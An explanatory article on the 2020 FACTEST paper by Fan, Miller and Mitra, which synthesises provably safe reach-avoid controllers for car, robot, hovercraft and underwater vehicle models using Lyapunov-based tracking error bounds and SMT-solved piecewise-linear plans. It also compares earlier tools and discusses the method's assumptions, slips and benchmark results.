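# Fast controller synthesis with safety guarantees for nonlinear vehicle models: the 2020 paper by Chuchu Fan, Kristina Miller and Sayan Mitra

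## Before 2020: from checking controllers to constructing them

*Fast and Guaranteed Safe Controller Synthesis for Nonlinear Vehicle Models* (Fan, Miller and Mitra, 2020) describes a method that constructs a controller for a car, a hovercraft or an underwater vehicle, along with a proof that the vehicle will reach a goal region without touching any obstacle on a known map. Their open-source program, FACTEST, usually finishes in under a second. Chuchu Fan was then at the California Institute of Technology. Kristina Miller and Sayan Mitra were at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, where Fan had earlier worked with Mitra on the related problem of proving that existing controllers are safe. Fan and colleagues presented the paper in July 2020 at Computer Aided Verification, a conference on machine-checked proofs about software and physical systems.

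### A car on a map of obstacles

Take a car that has to cross a yard with some walls in it. The state of the car is the list of numbers that one must know to predict its motion. In the simplest model there are three: the position $p_x, p_y$ and the heading $\theta$. The driver, human or automatic, sets two inputs, the speed $v$ and the turning rate $\omega$. The dynamics are the equations that link the two, with a dot for a rate of change:

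$$\dot p_x = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot p_y = v\sin\theta, \qquad \dot\theta = \omega.$$

The yard is the workspace. It has two dimensions, while the full state has three because it includes the heading. The sine and cosine make the model nonlinear. They also capture the fact that a car cannot slide sideways, so a path that looks fine on the map may be impossible to drive.

A controller is a rule for choosing the inputs. An open-loop controller applies a list of inputs fixed in advance, without observing the state. A feedback controller reads the current state and adjusts the inputs as it goes.

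The task here is a reach-avoid requirement. The car's position must stay outside the obstacles $O$ at every moment up to some final time, and be inside the goal region $G$ at that time. This must hold from every state in the initial set, since the car's exact starting position and heading are unknown. Most of the difficulty comes from this condition, because the initial set contains infinitely many states and test drives can try only finitely many of them.

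The survey *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Yin, Gao and Yu, 2024) distinguishes two approaches to the requirement, verification and synthesis. Verification checks whether a vehicle and its existing controller together meet the requirement. In synthesis, the choice of inputs is still open, and an algorithm has to construct a controller that provably meets the requirement.

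### Checking: C2E2 and DryVR

In 2015 Duggirala, Mitra and colleagues presented *C2E2*, a tool that uses simulations to prove whether a system is safe. The tool covers the set of initial states with small regions and simulates the system once from the centre of each. It then widens each trajectory into a tube that contains every trajectory starting in that region, so finitely many simulations can cover infinitely many initial states. If the tube misses the unsafe states, the whole region is safe. If a slice of the tube that the system certainly reaches lies entirely inside the unsafe states, the system is unsafe. Otherwise, the result is undecided, and the tool splits the region and tries again with thinner tubes. This is a form of reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every state the system can reach.

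The width of the tube comes from what the group calls a discrepancy function, a bound on how fast neighbouring trajectories $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ can drift apart:

$$\|\tau_1(t)-\tau_2(t)\| \le K\,\|\tau_1(0)-\tau_2(0)\|\,e^{\gamma t}.$$

For a model of a heart cell with a pacemaker, Duggirala and colleagues used $K = 3.8$ and $\gamma = -0.2$. With these values, two trajectories of the model that start 0.1 apart are at most about 0.05 apart after ten units of time. The general idea is older than C2E2. In his slides *Datadriven verification*, Mitra traces it through work by Kapinski and colleagues in 2000 and by Girard and Pappas in 2006.

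C2E2 users at first had to supply $K$ and $\gamma$ themselves. In *Meeting a Powertrain Verification Challenge*, Duggirala, Fan and colleagues automated this step and reported what was, to their knowledge, the first verification of an engine-control benchmark that others had posed as a challenge. But their method still started from equations, and for real vehicles engineers often have a mix of simulation code, block diagrams and look-up tables instead of clean equations.

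In *DRYVR*, Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017) therefore required only a simulator that can be run from any chosen starting state and an explicit graph of when the system may switch modes, such as from cruising to braking. DryVR learns the discrepancy function from simulation data. Fifteen to twenty runs typically gave a function that held for nearly all simulations, and the tool took a few minutes to determine whether the system was safe in cases such as emergency braking and lane merging. The guarantee is weaker, because the safety proof holds only if the learned function is correct, which is highly probable but not certain.

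Neither tool repairs anything. An engineer who gets a counterexample has to redesign the controller and run the check again.

### Constructing a controller with a logic solver

The group was already working on synthesis in 2015, the year C2E2 appeared. In *Controller Synthesis with Inductive Proofs for Piecewise Linear Systems*, Zhenqi Huang, Yu Wang, Mitra, Geir Dullerud and Swarat Chaudhuri used an SMT solver to search for a controller. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether some assignment of values satisfies a logical combination of constraints, and returns the values if so.

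Their example was a vehicle with four state variables: two position coordinates, speed and heading. Solvers of the time worked well with linear constraints but poorly with sines and cosines, so the authors divided the range of speeds and headings into 24 pieces and used an approximate linear model in each. The controller was a look-up table that divided the state space into 768 cells and assigned one input to each.

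The solver had to fill in this table and also find a proof that the table works. The proof has two parts:

- A set of states that contains the initial set, contains no unsafe state, and that the vehicle cannot leave in one step. A vehicle that starts inside such a set stays safe forever.
- A whole number for each cell, which is zero exactly at the goal, never rises along the motion, and falls within a fixed number of steps everywhere else. Since a whole number can fall only so many times before it hits zero, the vehicle must arrive.

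Computing exactly where a cell full of states goes in one step is hard, so the algorithm poses two versions of the problem, one too strict and one too lenient. If the strict version has a solution, that solution is a correct controller. If even the lenient version has none, then no controller of this form can be proved correct with this form of proof. Otherwise the algorithm divides the state space into smaller cells and tries again. The vehicle example produced roughly 7,000 constraints, and the solver took 10 minutes. For some maps the algorithm found a controller, and for others Huang and colleagues could prove that none existed within their template, which most planning methods cannot do.

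The proof, however, applies to the collection of linear models and not directly to the smooth model they approximate. The table is also the bottleneck, because its size grows quickly with the number of variables. If 768 cells are spread evenly over four variables, each variable gets only about five divisions, and adding a fifth variable at the same coarse resolution would raise the count to around 4,000.

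### RealSyn: separating the tracking from the planning

The next step got rid of the table. Fan, Mathur and colleagues (2018), in *Controller Synthesis Made Real*, all of them at Illinois, worked with linear systems in discrete time, where the state at the next step is

$$x[t+1] = A\,x[t] + B\,u[t] + d[t].$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are fixed matrices, $u$ is the input and $d$ is a bounded disturbance such as wind. They built the controller from two parts. One is a reference trajectory $x_{\rm ref}$, a planned motion with its own open-loop inputs $u_{\rm ref}$. The other is a tracking controller, a feedback rule that steers the real system toward the plan:

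$$u[t] = u_{\rm ref}[t] + K\,(x[t]-x_{\rm ref}[t]).$$

(This $K$ is a matrix of feedback gains and is unrelated to the $K$ in the discrepancy function.) Dividing the work this way was standard in control engineering. But the two parts depend on each other, and earlier methods that solved for both at once led to polynomial constraints whose degree grew with the length of the plan.

Fan and colleagues pulled the parts apart with a subtraction. The reference obeys the same equation as the real system, without the disturbance. Subtract one from the other, write $e$ for the tracking error $x - x_{\rm ref}$, and nearly everything cancels:

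$$e[t+1] = (A+BK)\,e[t] + d[t].$$

Neither $x_{\rm ref}$ nor $u_{\rm ref}$ appears. How the error evolves depends on the vehicle, the feedback gains and the disturbance, and it is the same whether the plan runs straight ahead or zigzags between walls. So one can choose $K$ first, by a textbook method, and compute the error bound before any plan exists. The bound takes the form of an ellipsoid around the reference state at each step, with radius

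$$r_t = \alpha^{t/2} r_0 + \sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\alpha^{i/2}\,\delta.$$

Here $r_0$ is the initial error, $\delta$ bounds the disturbance, and $\alpha$ is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the squared error. All lengths are measured in a norm chosen to keep $\alpha$ small. Suppose $\alpha = 0.81$, so that each step shrinks the error to 0.9 of its size, and let $r_0 = 1$ and $\delta = 0.02$. After ten steps the first term is about 0.35, and the accumulated disturbance adds about 0.13.

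The solver then only has to place a chain of ellipsoids of known size so that none touches an obstacle and the last one fits inside the goal. The authors enclosed the ellipsoids in boxes and required each box to lie entirely beyond one face of each obstacle. The resulting constraints are all linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or", which SMT solvers handle well. Each solution covers a ball of starting states, and the algorithm repeats until the balls cover the whole initial set.

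They called the tool RealSyn and ran it on 24 benchmark problems. In one, three vehicles had to reach a common goal without hitting obstacles or each other (12 dimensions). Another involved a platoon of ten vehicles (20 dimensions). With the fastest solver, RealSyn usually found a controller within 10 minutes. The largest system had 84 dimensions, but it only had to stay inside a safe box with no obstacles, so the 12-dimensional problem is better evidence that the method works for vehicles.

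Fan, Qin and colleagues (2021) note in the longer journal version, *Controller Synthesis for Linear System With Reach-Avoid Specifications*, that the ellipsoids are a special case of a Lyapunov function for the error. Such a function is a non-negative measure of the error that is zero when the error is zero and never increases while the controller runs. Many nonlinear systems also have Lyapunov functions, and the 2020 paper relies on them.

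### Why the subtraction fails for a car

The same cancellation does not work for the car. The difference between the real and the planned velocity along the $x$ axis is $v\cos\theta - v_{\rm ref}\cos\theta_{\rm ref}$, which does not reduce to a function of the error alone. For example, if both cars drive at the same speed and the real one points 0.1 radians (about six degrees) to the left of the plan, the real car drifts north when the plan runs east, but west when the plan runs north.

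Measuring the error in a frame that turns with the car removes the compass direction from the error equation, but the planned speed remains. At twice the speed, the same heading error carries the car off its planned path twice as fast. Sharp corners add to the problem, because when the planned heading jumps by ninety degrees at a waypoint, the heading error jumps too, however well the car was tracking the plan just before.

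So the error generally depends on the path, which makes the two halves of the problem interdependent again. Choosing a path with enough clearance requires the error bound, which can't be computed without the path.

### What others offered by 2019

Discrete abstraction handles nonlinear dynamics directly. The method divides the state space into finitely many cells, works out which cells each input can lead to, and treats the result as a game in which the controller picks an input and an opponent picks the worst possible outcome. A winning strategy for this game gives a controller. Tools of this kind include TuLiP, Pessoa and SCOTS, and in principle they can handle much richer requirements than reach-avoid, such as visiting several places in a set order.

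The number of cells grows rapidly with the number of variables. With fifty divisions per variable, the three-variable car needs 125,000 cells, and a vehicle with six variables needs more than 15 billion. When they wrote the RealSyn paper, Fan and colleagues found no published test of these tools on a system with more than five dimensions. In their own trial on a four-dimensional system, TuLiP had not finished dividing the space into cells after an hour.

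Sampling-based planners are at the other extreme. The best-known example, the rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT), samples random points in the free space and uses them to grow a tree of collision-free segments from the start until a branch reaches the goal. It is fully automatic and popular on real robots. But the form that Fan and colleagues criticise in the 2020 paper accounts only for the shape of the vehicle and of the free space, so it doesn't guarantee that a vehicle with real dynamics will follow the path without hitting a wall.

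Model predictive control accounts for the system's dynamics. It solves an optimisation problem over a short horizon, applies the first input, and solves again from the new state. But obstacles make the safe region non-convex, and Fan and colleagues point out in the journal article on RealSyn that such problems are hard to solve within each control interval for systems with many dimensions.

The earlier methods most similar to the 2020 one precompute how far a vehicle can stray from its planned path. FaSTrack, which Sylvia Herbert, Claire Tomlin and colleagues published in 2017, treats tracking as a pursuit game in which the real vehicle chases a simpler planning model that moves so as to be as hard to follow as possible. The solution gives a "safety bubble", an error bound that holds for any path the planner may choose, so path-independent bounds for nonlinear vehicles existed before 2020.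 But FaSTrack obtains its bound by solving a partial differential equation offline, normally on a grid, and the amount of computation grows steeply with every added variable.

In the same year, Anirudha Majumdar and Russ Tedrake described funnel libraries, which are collections of short manoeuvres, each with a precomputed tube around it. The vehicle chains these manoeuvres together at run time, so it is limited to those in the library.

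Reachability-based Trajectory Design (RTD) also computes its reachable sets in advance, for a whole family of manoeuvres, and uses them while driving to rule out any manoeuvre that could end in a collision. In *Guaranteed Safe Reachability-based Trajectory Design for a High-Fidelity, Autonomous Passenger Vehicle*, Vaskov, Sharma and colleagues (2019) applied RTD, previously used on small robots, to a detailed simulation of a passenger car with a full powertrain and tyre model. The car drove safely at up to 15 metres per second on a two-lane road, around obstacles it detected only when they came within sensor range. This setting is harder than that of the 2020 paper, where the map is fully known, but RTD's offline computation must be repeated for each new vehicle.

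## The 2020 paper: bounding the error before the path is known

Fan and colleagues obtain their error bounds from a one-line formula, whereas FaSTrack and RTD obtain theirs from long offline computations. They start from a feedback law for wheeled robots and its Lyapunov function, both of which Kanayama, Kimura and colleagues worked out in *A Stable Tracking Control Method for an Autonomous Mobile Robot* (1990). The 2020 paper extends the 1990 proof to paths with corners.

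### Steering by the error as seen from the car

Suppose the planned car is at $(x_{\rm ref}, y_{\rm ref})$ with heading $\theta_{\rm ref}$, while the real car is at $(p_x, p_y)$ with heading $\theta$. The tracking error, measured along the real car's own axes, is

$$e_x = \cos\theta\,(x_{\rm ref}-p_x) + \sin\theta\,(y_{\rm ref}-p_y),$$
$$e_y = -\sin\theta\,(x_{\rm ref}-p_x) + \cos\theta\,(y_{\rm ref}-p_y),$$
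$$e_\theta = \theta_{\rm ref}-\theta.$$

$e_x$ is how far the planned car is ahead of the real car, $e_y$ is how far it is to the left, and $e_\theta$ is the angle by which the real car must turn left to face the same way. Rotating the axes doesn't change distances, so $e_x^2+e_y^2$ is still the squared distance between the two cars on the map.

The tracking controller sets the speed and the turning rate to

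$$v = v_{\rm ref}\cos e_\theta + k_1 e_x, \qquad \omega = \omega_{\rm ref} + v_{\rm ref}\,(k_2 e_y + k_3 \sin e_\theta),$$

where $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ are positive gains that the engineer chooses. The car speeds up when it has fallen behind ($k_1$), steers toward the planned position when that lies to one side ($k_2$), and turns to match the planned heading ($k_3$). On a straight segment $\omega_{\rm ref}$ is zero.

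### Why the error measure never rises on a segment

The Lyapunov function is

$$V = \tfrac12\,(e_x^2+e_y^2) + \frac{1-\cos e_\theta}{k_2}.$$

The first part is half the squared distance between the two cars. The second depends only on the difference in their headings, and ranges from 0 when they face the same way to $2/k_2$ when they face opposite ways.

Under the control law, the errors change at the rates

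$$\dot e_x = \omega e_y - k_1 e_x, \qquad \dot e_y = -\omega e_x + v_{\rm ref}\sin e_\theta, \qquad \dot e_\theta = -v_{\rm ref}\,(k_2 e_y + k_3\sin e_\theta).$$

To get the rate of change of $V$, multiply the first by $e_x$, the second by $e_y$ and the third by $\sin e_\theta/k_2$, and add. The two terms with $\omega$ cancel, because turning the car rotates the position error without lengthening it. The heading error contributes $v_{\rm ref}\,e_y\sin e_\theta$ to the distance part, and the steering term $k_2 e_y$ takes exactly the same amount off the heading part (the reason for the odd-looking weight $1/k_2$). What remains is

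$$\dot V = -k_1 e_x^2 - \frac{v_{\rm ref}\,k_3 \sin^2 e_\theta}{k_2},$$

which is never positive as long as the car is not supposed to drive backwards.

The method can bound the error before the path is known because $V$ cannot rise under any plan, even though different plans produce different errors over time. If $V$ is below some value at the start of a segment, it stays below that value until the end, whatever the segment's direction, length or speed. This is Lemma 1 of the paper, a standard fact about Lyapunov functions.

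Let $\ell$ be the largest possible distance between the real and the planned starting position. The heading of the first segment depends on the first waypoint, which is not yet known, so the bound has to cover the worst case, $V \le \ell^2/2 + 2/k_2$. Half the squared distance between the real and planned positions never exceeds $V$, so the car stays within $\sqrt{\ell^2 + 4/k_2}$ of its planned position throughout the first segment.

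### Around the corner

The planned heading jumps at a waypoint. No bounded input could make a car follow that jump, so the plan as a whole is only a reference for the car to track. The heading error and $V$ also jump, so the calculation above doesn't apply at that instant.

The position error doesn't jump, though. The planned position moves continuously through the waypoint, and so does the real car. Just before the corner, half the squared distance is at most $\ell^2/2 + 2/k_2$, and just after it the distance is the same. The heading part may now have any value, but no value above $2/k_2$. So $V$ is at most $\ell^2/2 + 4/k_2$ at the start of the second segment, and by Lemma 1 it stays there. Every further corner adds another $2/k_2$. On segment $i$ this gives

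$$\text{distance from plan} \;\le\; \sqrt{\ell^2 + \frac{4i}{k_2}}.$$

The only information about the path in the formula is the segment's number. The bound grows with the number of corners, unlike RealSyn's bound for linear systems, which grew or shrank with the number of time steps.

Fan and colleagues state the argument for any vehicle that meets certain conditions. Split the error into a position part $e_p$ and the rest, $e_r$. Lemma 2 requires that:

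- a single function $V = \alpha(e_p) + \beta(e_r)$ is a Lyapunov function for the error on every segment;
- $e_p$ is continuous, also at the waypoints, and so is the function $\alpha$;
- $\beta$ always lies between two fixed numbers, $b_l$ and $b_u$;
- $V$ is at most $\varepsilon_0$ at the start.

Then $V \le \varepsilon_i$ throughout segment $i$, with $\varepsilon_1 = \varepsilon_0$ and $\varepsilon_i = \varepsilon_{i-1} + b_u - b_l$. Lemma 3 converts this into a distance. If $\alpha$ is a constant $c$ times the squared distance from the plan, the vehicle stays within

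$$\ell_i = \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon_i - b_l}{c}}$$

of its planned position. For the car, $c = \tfrac12$, $b_l = 0$ and $b_u = 2/k_2$, which gives back the formula above.

### The other three vehicles

The hovercraft model adds a height $z$ to the car model. Its controller sets the vertical speed to the planned vertical speed plus $k_4 e_z$, and its Lyapunov function gains a term $\tfrac12 e_z^2$. The bound is the same as the car's, with distances measured in three dimensions.

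The underwater vehicle has three angles, roll, pitch and yaw, and each contributes a term of the form $k_j(1-\cos(\cdot))$. The sum of these terms lies between 0 and $2(k_1+k_2+k_3)$, so the distance bound is $\sqrt{\ell^2 + 4i\,(k_1+k_2+k_3)}$. Here smaller gains give a narrower tube, but the feedback law divides by two of the gains, so a narrower tube again requires the vehicle to turn harder.

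The fourth model, called simply the robot, moves exactly as the car does but stores the sine and cosine of its heading as two state variables. Its Lyapunov function is

$$V = \frac{k}{2}(e_x^2+e_y^2) + \frac{e_s^2+e_c^2}{2(1+e_c/a)}, \qquad e_s = \sin e_\theta,\quad e_c = \cos e_\theta - 1,$$

with constants $k>0$ and $a>2$. The tool's website puts the heading term between 2 and $2a/(a-2)$. The upper limit is right, but the lower one looks like a slip, because at zero heading error both $e_s$ and $e_c$ are zero, and so is the term.

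The difference matters if someone puts the numbers into the lemmas. With $b_l = 0$, the squared distance bound on segment $i$ is $\ell^2 + \frac{2i}{k}\cdot\frac{2a}{a-2}$. With $b_l = 2$ it is only $\ell^2 + \frac{2i}{k}\cdot\frac{4}{a-2}$. For illustrative values $a = 10$, $k = 100$ and $\ell = 0.2$, the correct bound on segment 6 is 0.58 and the other is 0.32, so a path planned with the smaller number could pass too close to a wall. For very large $a$ the wrong version would make corners cost almost nothing. The lemmas themselves are unaffected, since they take $b_l$ and $b_u$ as given, and whether the slip touches any result for the robot depends on which constant the program uses. (A minus sign is also missing from the website's final formula for $\dot V$ of the underwater vehicle. Carrying out the substitution restores it.)

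### How wide the tube gets

Here is what the car's formula gives for $k_2 = 100$. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from the paper.

| Segment | Bound for $\ell = 0.2$ | Bound for $\ell = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| 25 | 1.02 | 1.00 |

The tube around the plan widens with every segment, so a route with many turns needs wider gaps near its end than near its beginning. Knowing the starting position more precisely helps less with each segment, and by segment 6 even a perfectly known start narrows the tube by less than a tenth. When the algorithm finds no path, it divides the initial set into smaller pieces, but this has limited benefit because it shrinks $\ell$ without changing the $4i/k_2$ term.

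Much of this width is slack. When a car that was facing the right way takes a right-angled corner, the heading part rises by $1/k_2$, half of what the bound allows for. The bound also ignores how the controller pulls the car back toward the plan on a long straight segment. Kanayama and colleagues measured steady errors of about 2 millimetres on their robot at 30 centimetres per second. But $\dot V$ alone does not guarantee a minimum rate of recovery. When the car is level with the plan and parallel to it but offset to one side, $e_x$ and $e_\theta$ are both zero, so $\dot V$ is zero too, however large the offset. Later work from the group uses reachability analysis to get tighter bounds.

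The corners cause all of the growth in the error bound. The calculation of $\dot V$ also works on a curved plan that the car could actually drive, because $\omega_{\rm ref}$ drops out of it. On such a plan the bound would stay at $\sqrt{\ell^2+4/k_2}$ for the whole trip. Fan and colleagues name a broader class of reference trajectories as a way to reduce the error bounds. They chose straight lines, despite the growing tube, because these turn the search for a path into linear constraints.

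### What a narrow tube demands of the steering

Raising $k_2$ is the obvious way to narrow the tube. Increasing it from 100 to 400 lowers the bound on segment 6 from 0.53 to 0.32. In theory, raising $k_2$ has no drawback and can make the corner terms arbitrarily small.

The drawback of a large $k_2$ is that the controller commands faster turns, because the control law multiplies the sideways error by $k_2$. At a planned speed of 1 with no heading error, $k_2 = 100$ and a sideways error of 0.2 produce a command of $1 \times 100 \times 0.2 = 20$ radians per second, about three full turns every second. With $k_2 = 400$, the command is 80 radians per second. The lemmas allow such gains, but the proof applies to an idealized car that carries out every command instantly. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their conclusion, where they list making the controller respect actuator limits automatically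 as future work.

The problem was already clear in 1990. Kanayama and colleagues ran their controller on a real robot, Yamabico-11, with a $k_2$ of 64 per square metre, a $k_3$ of 16 per metre and a turning limit of 0.8 radians per second. At 0.3 metres per second, a sideways error of about 4 centimetres makes the controller command the full 0.8 radians per second. A right-angled corner in the plan makes it command 4.8, six times the limit. They warned that paths with such breaks can require velocities a real vehicle cannot reach, or accelerations that make its wheels slip. They added a limiter that caps both, which slowed the robot's response. Their stability proof assumes that the robot reaches its commanded velocities perfectly, so it doesn't cover the limiter, and neither does the 2020 bound.

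Even without the limiter, these gains would give a fairly wide tube. If the starting position is known exactly, the 2020 formula allows Yamabico-11 to stray up to 0.25 metres on the first segment and 0.61 metres on the sixth. For comparison, the robot's wheels were 0.52 metres apart.

Driving slowly partly solves this problem, because the steering demand is proportional to the planned speed, which doesn't appear in the bound. With $k_2 = 100$ and a sideways error of 0.2, a vehicle limited to 0.8 radians per second could meet the demand at a speed of 0.04. That speed may be acceptable for a warehouse robot that can turn on the spot.

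A slower plan doesn't help an ordinary car, whose steering limits the ratio of turning rate to speed. When a car arrives at a right-angled corner exactly on plan, the control law sets its speed to $v_{\rm ref}\cos 90^\circ = 0$ and its turning rate to $v_{\rm ref}k_3$ in the direction of the corner, so the car has to spin in place. At a sharper corner it starts by reversing. An ordinary car can't spin in place however slow the plan is, and the three-variable model allows it only because it treats speed and turning rate as independent inputs.

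Xue and Yong (2026), in *Robust Tracking of Curvature-Constrained Paths for Uncertain Dubins Systems*, study a vehicle that drives forward at a fixed nominal speed and cannot turn more tightly than a radius $R$. Disturbances such as wheel slip change its actual speed and turning rate by bounded fractions. The controller always steers as hard as it can, to one side or the other, according to a combination of the sideways and heading errors. They prove that both errors stay within a fixed set and converge to zero, provided the path is smooth and its curves are gentler than the vehicle's own limit. With disturbances of up to 10 per cent, a path needs a radius of at least about $1.44R$ for the guarantee to cover the largest possible set of starting errors.

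A plan made of straight segments fails that condition at every waypoint, so someone would have to round the corners and then check the rounded path against the obstacles again. Constant switching from one side to the other can also damage hardware, and when Xue and Yong smooth the steering to prevent this, they lose the proof that the errors go to zero.

### What the engineer supplies, and what the proof assumes

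The user of the 2020 method has to provide the tracking controller and a Lyapunov function that meets the conditions of Lemmas 2 and 3. Fan and colleagues call developing such controllers "non-trivial, far from automatic, yet bread and butter of control engineers". The requirement is still milder than that of methods which need a control Lyapunov function for the whole task of reaching the goal safely, because here the function only has to handle the tracking error, not the obstacles or the goal.

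The 2020 paper automates only part of the synthesis. Its algorithm constructs the plan, but a person who understands the vehicle has to construct the feedback rule and prove it stable. In the earlier work on linear vehicles, Huang and colleagues had the solver fill in the entire controller, and RealSyn took only its feedback gains from a textbook method. Extending synthesis to nonlinear vehicles therefore made it less automatic, and Fan and colleagues list automating the manual part as another task for the future.

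The guarantee also assumes that the equations describe the vehicle exactly and that the controller knows the true position and heading at every moment. The second assumption is a strong one. Yamabico-11, for example, estimated its position by dead reckoning, adding up its own movements, and the measured tracks that Kanayama and colleagues plotted come from that same estimate. The reach-avoid requirement also treats the vehicle as a point, so a real vehicle needs extra clearance for its body.

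The paper has no disturbance term either, although RealSyn had one and Fan and colleagues criticize sampling-based planners for not being robust to disturbances and model errors. Adding one would be hard within the same argument. A gust that pushes the car sideways raises $V$, and in the parallel-lane situation, where $\dot V$ is zero, the proof has no guaranteed decrease to offset this increase. The car might well stay close to its plan in a steady wind, but Lemma 1 would no longer guarantee it.

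In *Certified Hierarchical Planning and Tracking* (2026), Li, Kurtz and colleagues address several of these gaps. They let $V$ rise while the error is small and require it to fall only where $V \ge 1$, for every allowed disturbance and every allowed input to the planner. An error that starts in the region $V \le 1$ then stays there, so the bound is constant. Their planned motion follows the equations of a simpler vehicle model and never jumps, so the bound needs no extra allowance for corners.

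Neural networks represent the controller and $V$, and training them together with the error bound removes the need to find a Lyapunov function by hand. An extra layer can cap the controller's output at the actuator limits, and the proof then applies to the capped controller. An SMT solver searches for states that violate the conditions, and any it finds are added to the training data. When it finds none, the bound holds within the region searched, up to the solver's numerical precision. The engineer still has to write down the vehicle's equations and choose an error measure whose motion depends only on the error, the inputs and the disturbance. Kanayama and colleagues made the same kind of choice when they measured the error in the car's frame of reference.

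## The 2020 paper: finding the path, and the test results

Once the error bounds $\ell_1, \ell_2, \dots$ are known, the remaining problem is geometric. The algorithm must find a chain of straight segments from the start to the goal, where segment $i$ stays at least $\ell_i$ away from every obstacle. Fan and colleagues write this as a set of linear inequalities and pass it to Yices, an SMT solver.

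### Bloated obstacles and a shrunken goal

Each obstacle is a polytope, a convex shape with flat faces, such as a rectangle or a box. A point $q$ lies inside it when $h_s \cdot q \le b_s$ for every face $s$, where $h_s$ is a vector of length one that points straight out of the face. Bloating the obstacle by $\ell$ moves every face outward by that distance, which replaces $b_s$ with $b_s + \ell$. The goal is also a polytope, and its faces move inward by the bound for the last segment, so that the vehicle ends inside the real goal if the plan ends inside the shrunken one.

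The bound grows with every segment, so a plan with more segments has a smaller goal to reach. For example, with $k_2 = 100$ and a starting error of up to 0.2, a goal two units wide disappears for a plan of 25 segments.

It isn't enough to keep the waypoints clear of the bloated obstacles, since the line between two safe waypoints can still cut through a wall. Fan and colleagues therefore require both ends of a segment to lie beyond the same face of the bloated obstacle. The points beyond one face form a half-space, and a straight line between two points of a half-space never leaves it. For waypoints $p_0, \dots, p_k$ the full condition is

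$$\bigwedge_{i=1}^{k}\;\bigwedge_{\text{obstacles}}\;\bigvee_{\text{faces } s}\big(h_s\cdot p_{i-1} > b_s+\ell_i \;\wedge\; h_s\cdot p_i > b_s+\ell_i\big),$$

together with the requirement that $p_k$ lie in the shrunken goal. ($\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ means "or".) The bounds $\ell_i$ are plain numbers by this stage, so the only unknowns are the coordinates of the waypoints.

### A safe segment that fails the test

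The same-face test is sufficient for safety but not necessary. For example, the segment from $(0, 1.5)$ to $(1.5, 4)$ misses the square $[1,2]\times[1,2]$, before any bloating, by about 0.6 at the upper left corner. But it fails the test because one end is beyond only the left face and the other is beyond only the top face.

An extra waypoint at $(0,4)$ fixes this. The first piece of the path then runs entirely to the left of the square and the second entirely above it. A waypoint at $(0.6, 2.5)$ would also work, and it lies on the original segment, so the path stays straight. In general, any straight segment that misses a bloated obstacle can be cut into finitely many pieces that each pass the test.

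However, the extra waypoint means that all later segments need more clearance than before. The error bound increases at every waypoint as if the path turned a corner there, even if the heading doesn't change.

Moving the faces outward also adds some unnecessary clearance at the corners, because the bloated square has sharp corners instead of rounded ones. Its upper left corner touches the segment once $\ell$ reaches about 0.44, although the segment is 0.6 from the original square.

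Fan and colleagues overlook the gap in the test when they write that their planner will find a path with $k$ segments in the bloated map whenever one exists. In the example, with a small goal around $(1.5, 4)$, a one-segment path exists, but the planner needs two segments.

### How hard the solver has to work

The number of constraints grows in proportion to the total number of obstacle faces when the number of segments is fixed, and in proportion to the number of segments when the map is fixed. It doesn't depend on the vehicle's other state variables.

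The number of constraints grows linearly, but solving time can grow faster because the solver has to choose a face for every pair of obstacle and segment. The largest test in the paper has 19 obstacles and a path of 26 segments, which makes 494 pairs. If every obstacle has four faces, there are more than $10^{297}$ possible combinations. SMT solvers rule out most combinations without trying them, but the method doesn't guarantee that they will do so quickly on every map.

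On the paper's maps, the car's running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of pairs. The search starts with one segment and adds one at a time, so it fails 25 times before finding a path of 26 segments. Over all attempts, there are 189 pairs for the smallest Zigzag test, 792 for the Maze and 6,669 for the largest test. Dividing the car's running times by these numbers gives roughly 0.2 milliseconds per pair in all three cases. Three maps are a small sample, but they show no sign of an explosion in running time.

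### The full algorithm

The user supplies the vehicle model, the tracking controller with its Lyapunov function, the map, a constant speed, and limits on the number of segments and of divisions. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. Take the whole initial set, place the start of the plan at its centre, and compute the error bounds from the largest possible starting error.
2. Ask the solver for a path with one segment, then two, and so on up to the limit.
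3. If the solver returns waypoints, join them into a reference trajectory at the given speed and store it with the set of starting states it covers.
4. If the limit is reached without a path, divide the set into smaller pieces and repeat the steps for each piece, with its own centre and its own tighter bounds.

The search ends when every piece has a plan or the limit on divisions is reached.

Fan and colleagues' soundness theorem has two parts. First, the pieces with plans and any leftover pieces together contain the entire initial set. Second, a vehicle that starts anywhere in a piece with a plan and follows that plan reaches the goal and avoids all obstacles. This guarantee does not cover leftover pieces. The proof combines the earlier results that the vehicle stays within $\ell_i$ of the plan and that the plan stays more than $\ell_i$ away from the obstacles.

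After a division, each piece of the initial set has its own plan, so the vehicle must determine which piece it is in before it sets off. This adds no new requirement, since the tracking controller already needs the exact state. The initial set therefore represents starting states that the engineer cannot predict at design time but that the vehicle must be able to measure.

A failed search does not prove that the task is impossible. The vehicle may be able to follow a curved path, or a path with more segments than the limit allows. The error bound is loose, so the bloated obstacles may close a gap that the vehicle would pass through safely. Different gains or a different tracking controller could also reopen the gap. Unlike the 2015 method of Huang and colleagues, the 2020 algorithm cannot even prove that no controller of its own form exists.

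### Sixteen runs on six maps

Fan and colleagues report 16 runs with four vehicles. The car and the robot drove on four flat maps, and the hovercraft and the underwater vehicle moved through two 3D tunnels. One flat map, the SCOTS scenario, comes from the SCOTS tool's example problem. When a table cell has two values, the first is for the first vehicle named.

| Map | Vehicles | Obstacles | Radius of initial set | Time (s) | Segments per plan | Pieces of initial set |
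|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zigzag 1 | car, robot | 9 | 0.2 | 0.037, 0.038 | 6 | 1 |
| Zigzag 2 | car, robot | 9 | 0.4 | 0.212, 0.227 | 4 | 6 |
| Zigzag 3 | car, robot | 9 | 0.8 | 0.915, 0.911 | 5–6 | 16 |
| Barrier | car, robot | 6 | 0.707 | 0.697, 0.645 | 2–4 | 25, 22 |
| Maze | car, robot | 22 | 0.2 | 0.174, 0.180 | 8 | 1 |
| SCOTS scenario | car, robot | 19 | 0.07 | 1.541, 1.623 | 26 | 1 |
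| L-tunnel | hovercraft, underwater vehicle | 10 | 0.173, 1.732 | 0.060, 0.063 | 5 | 1 |
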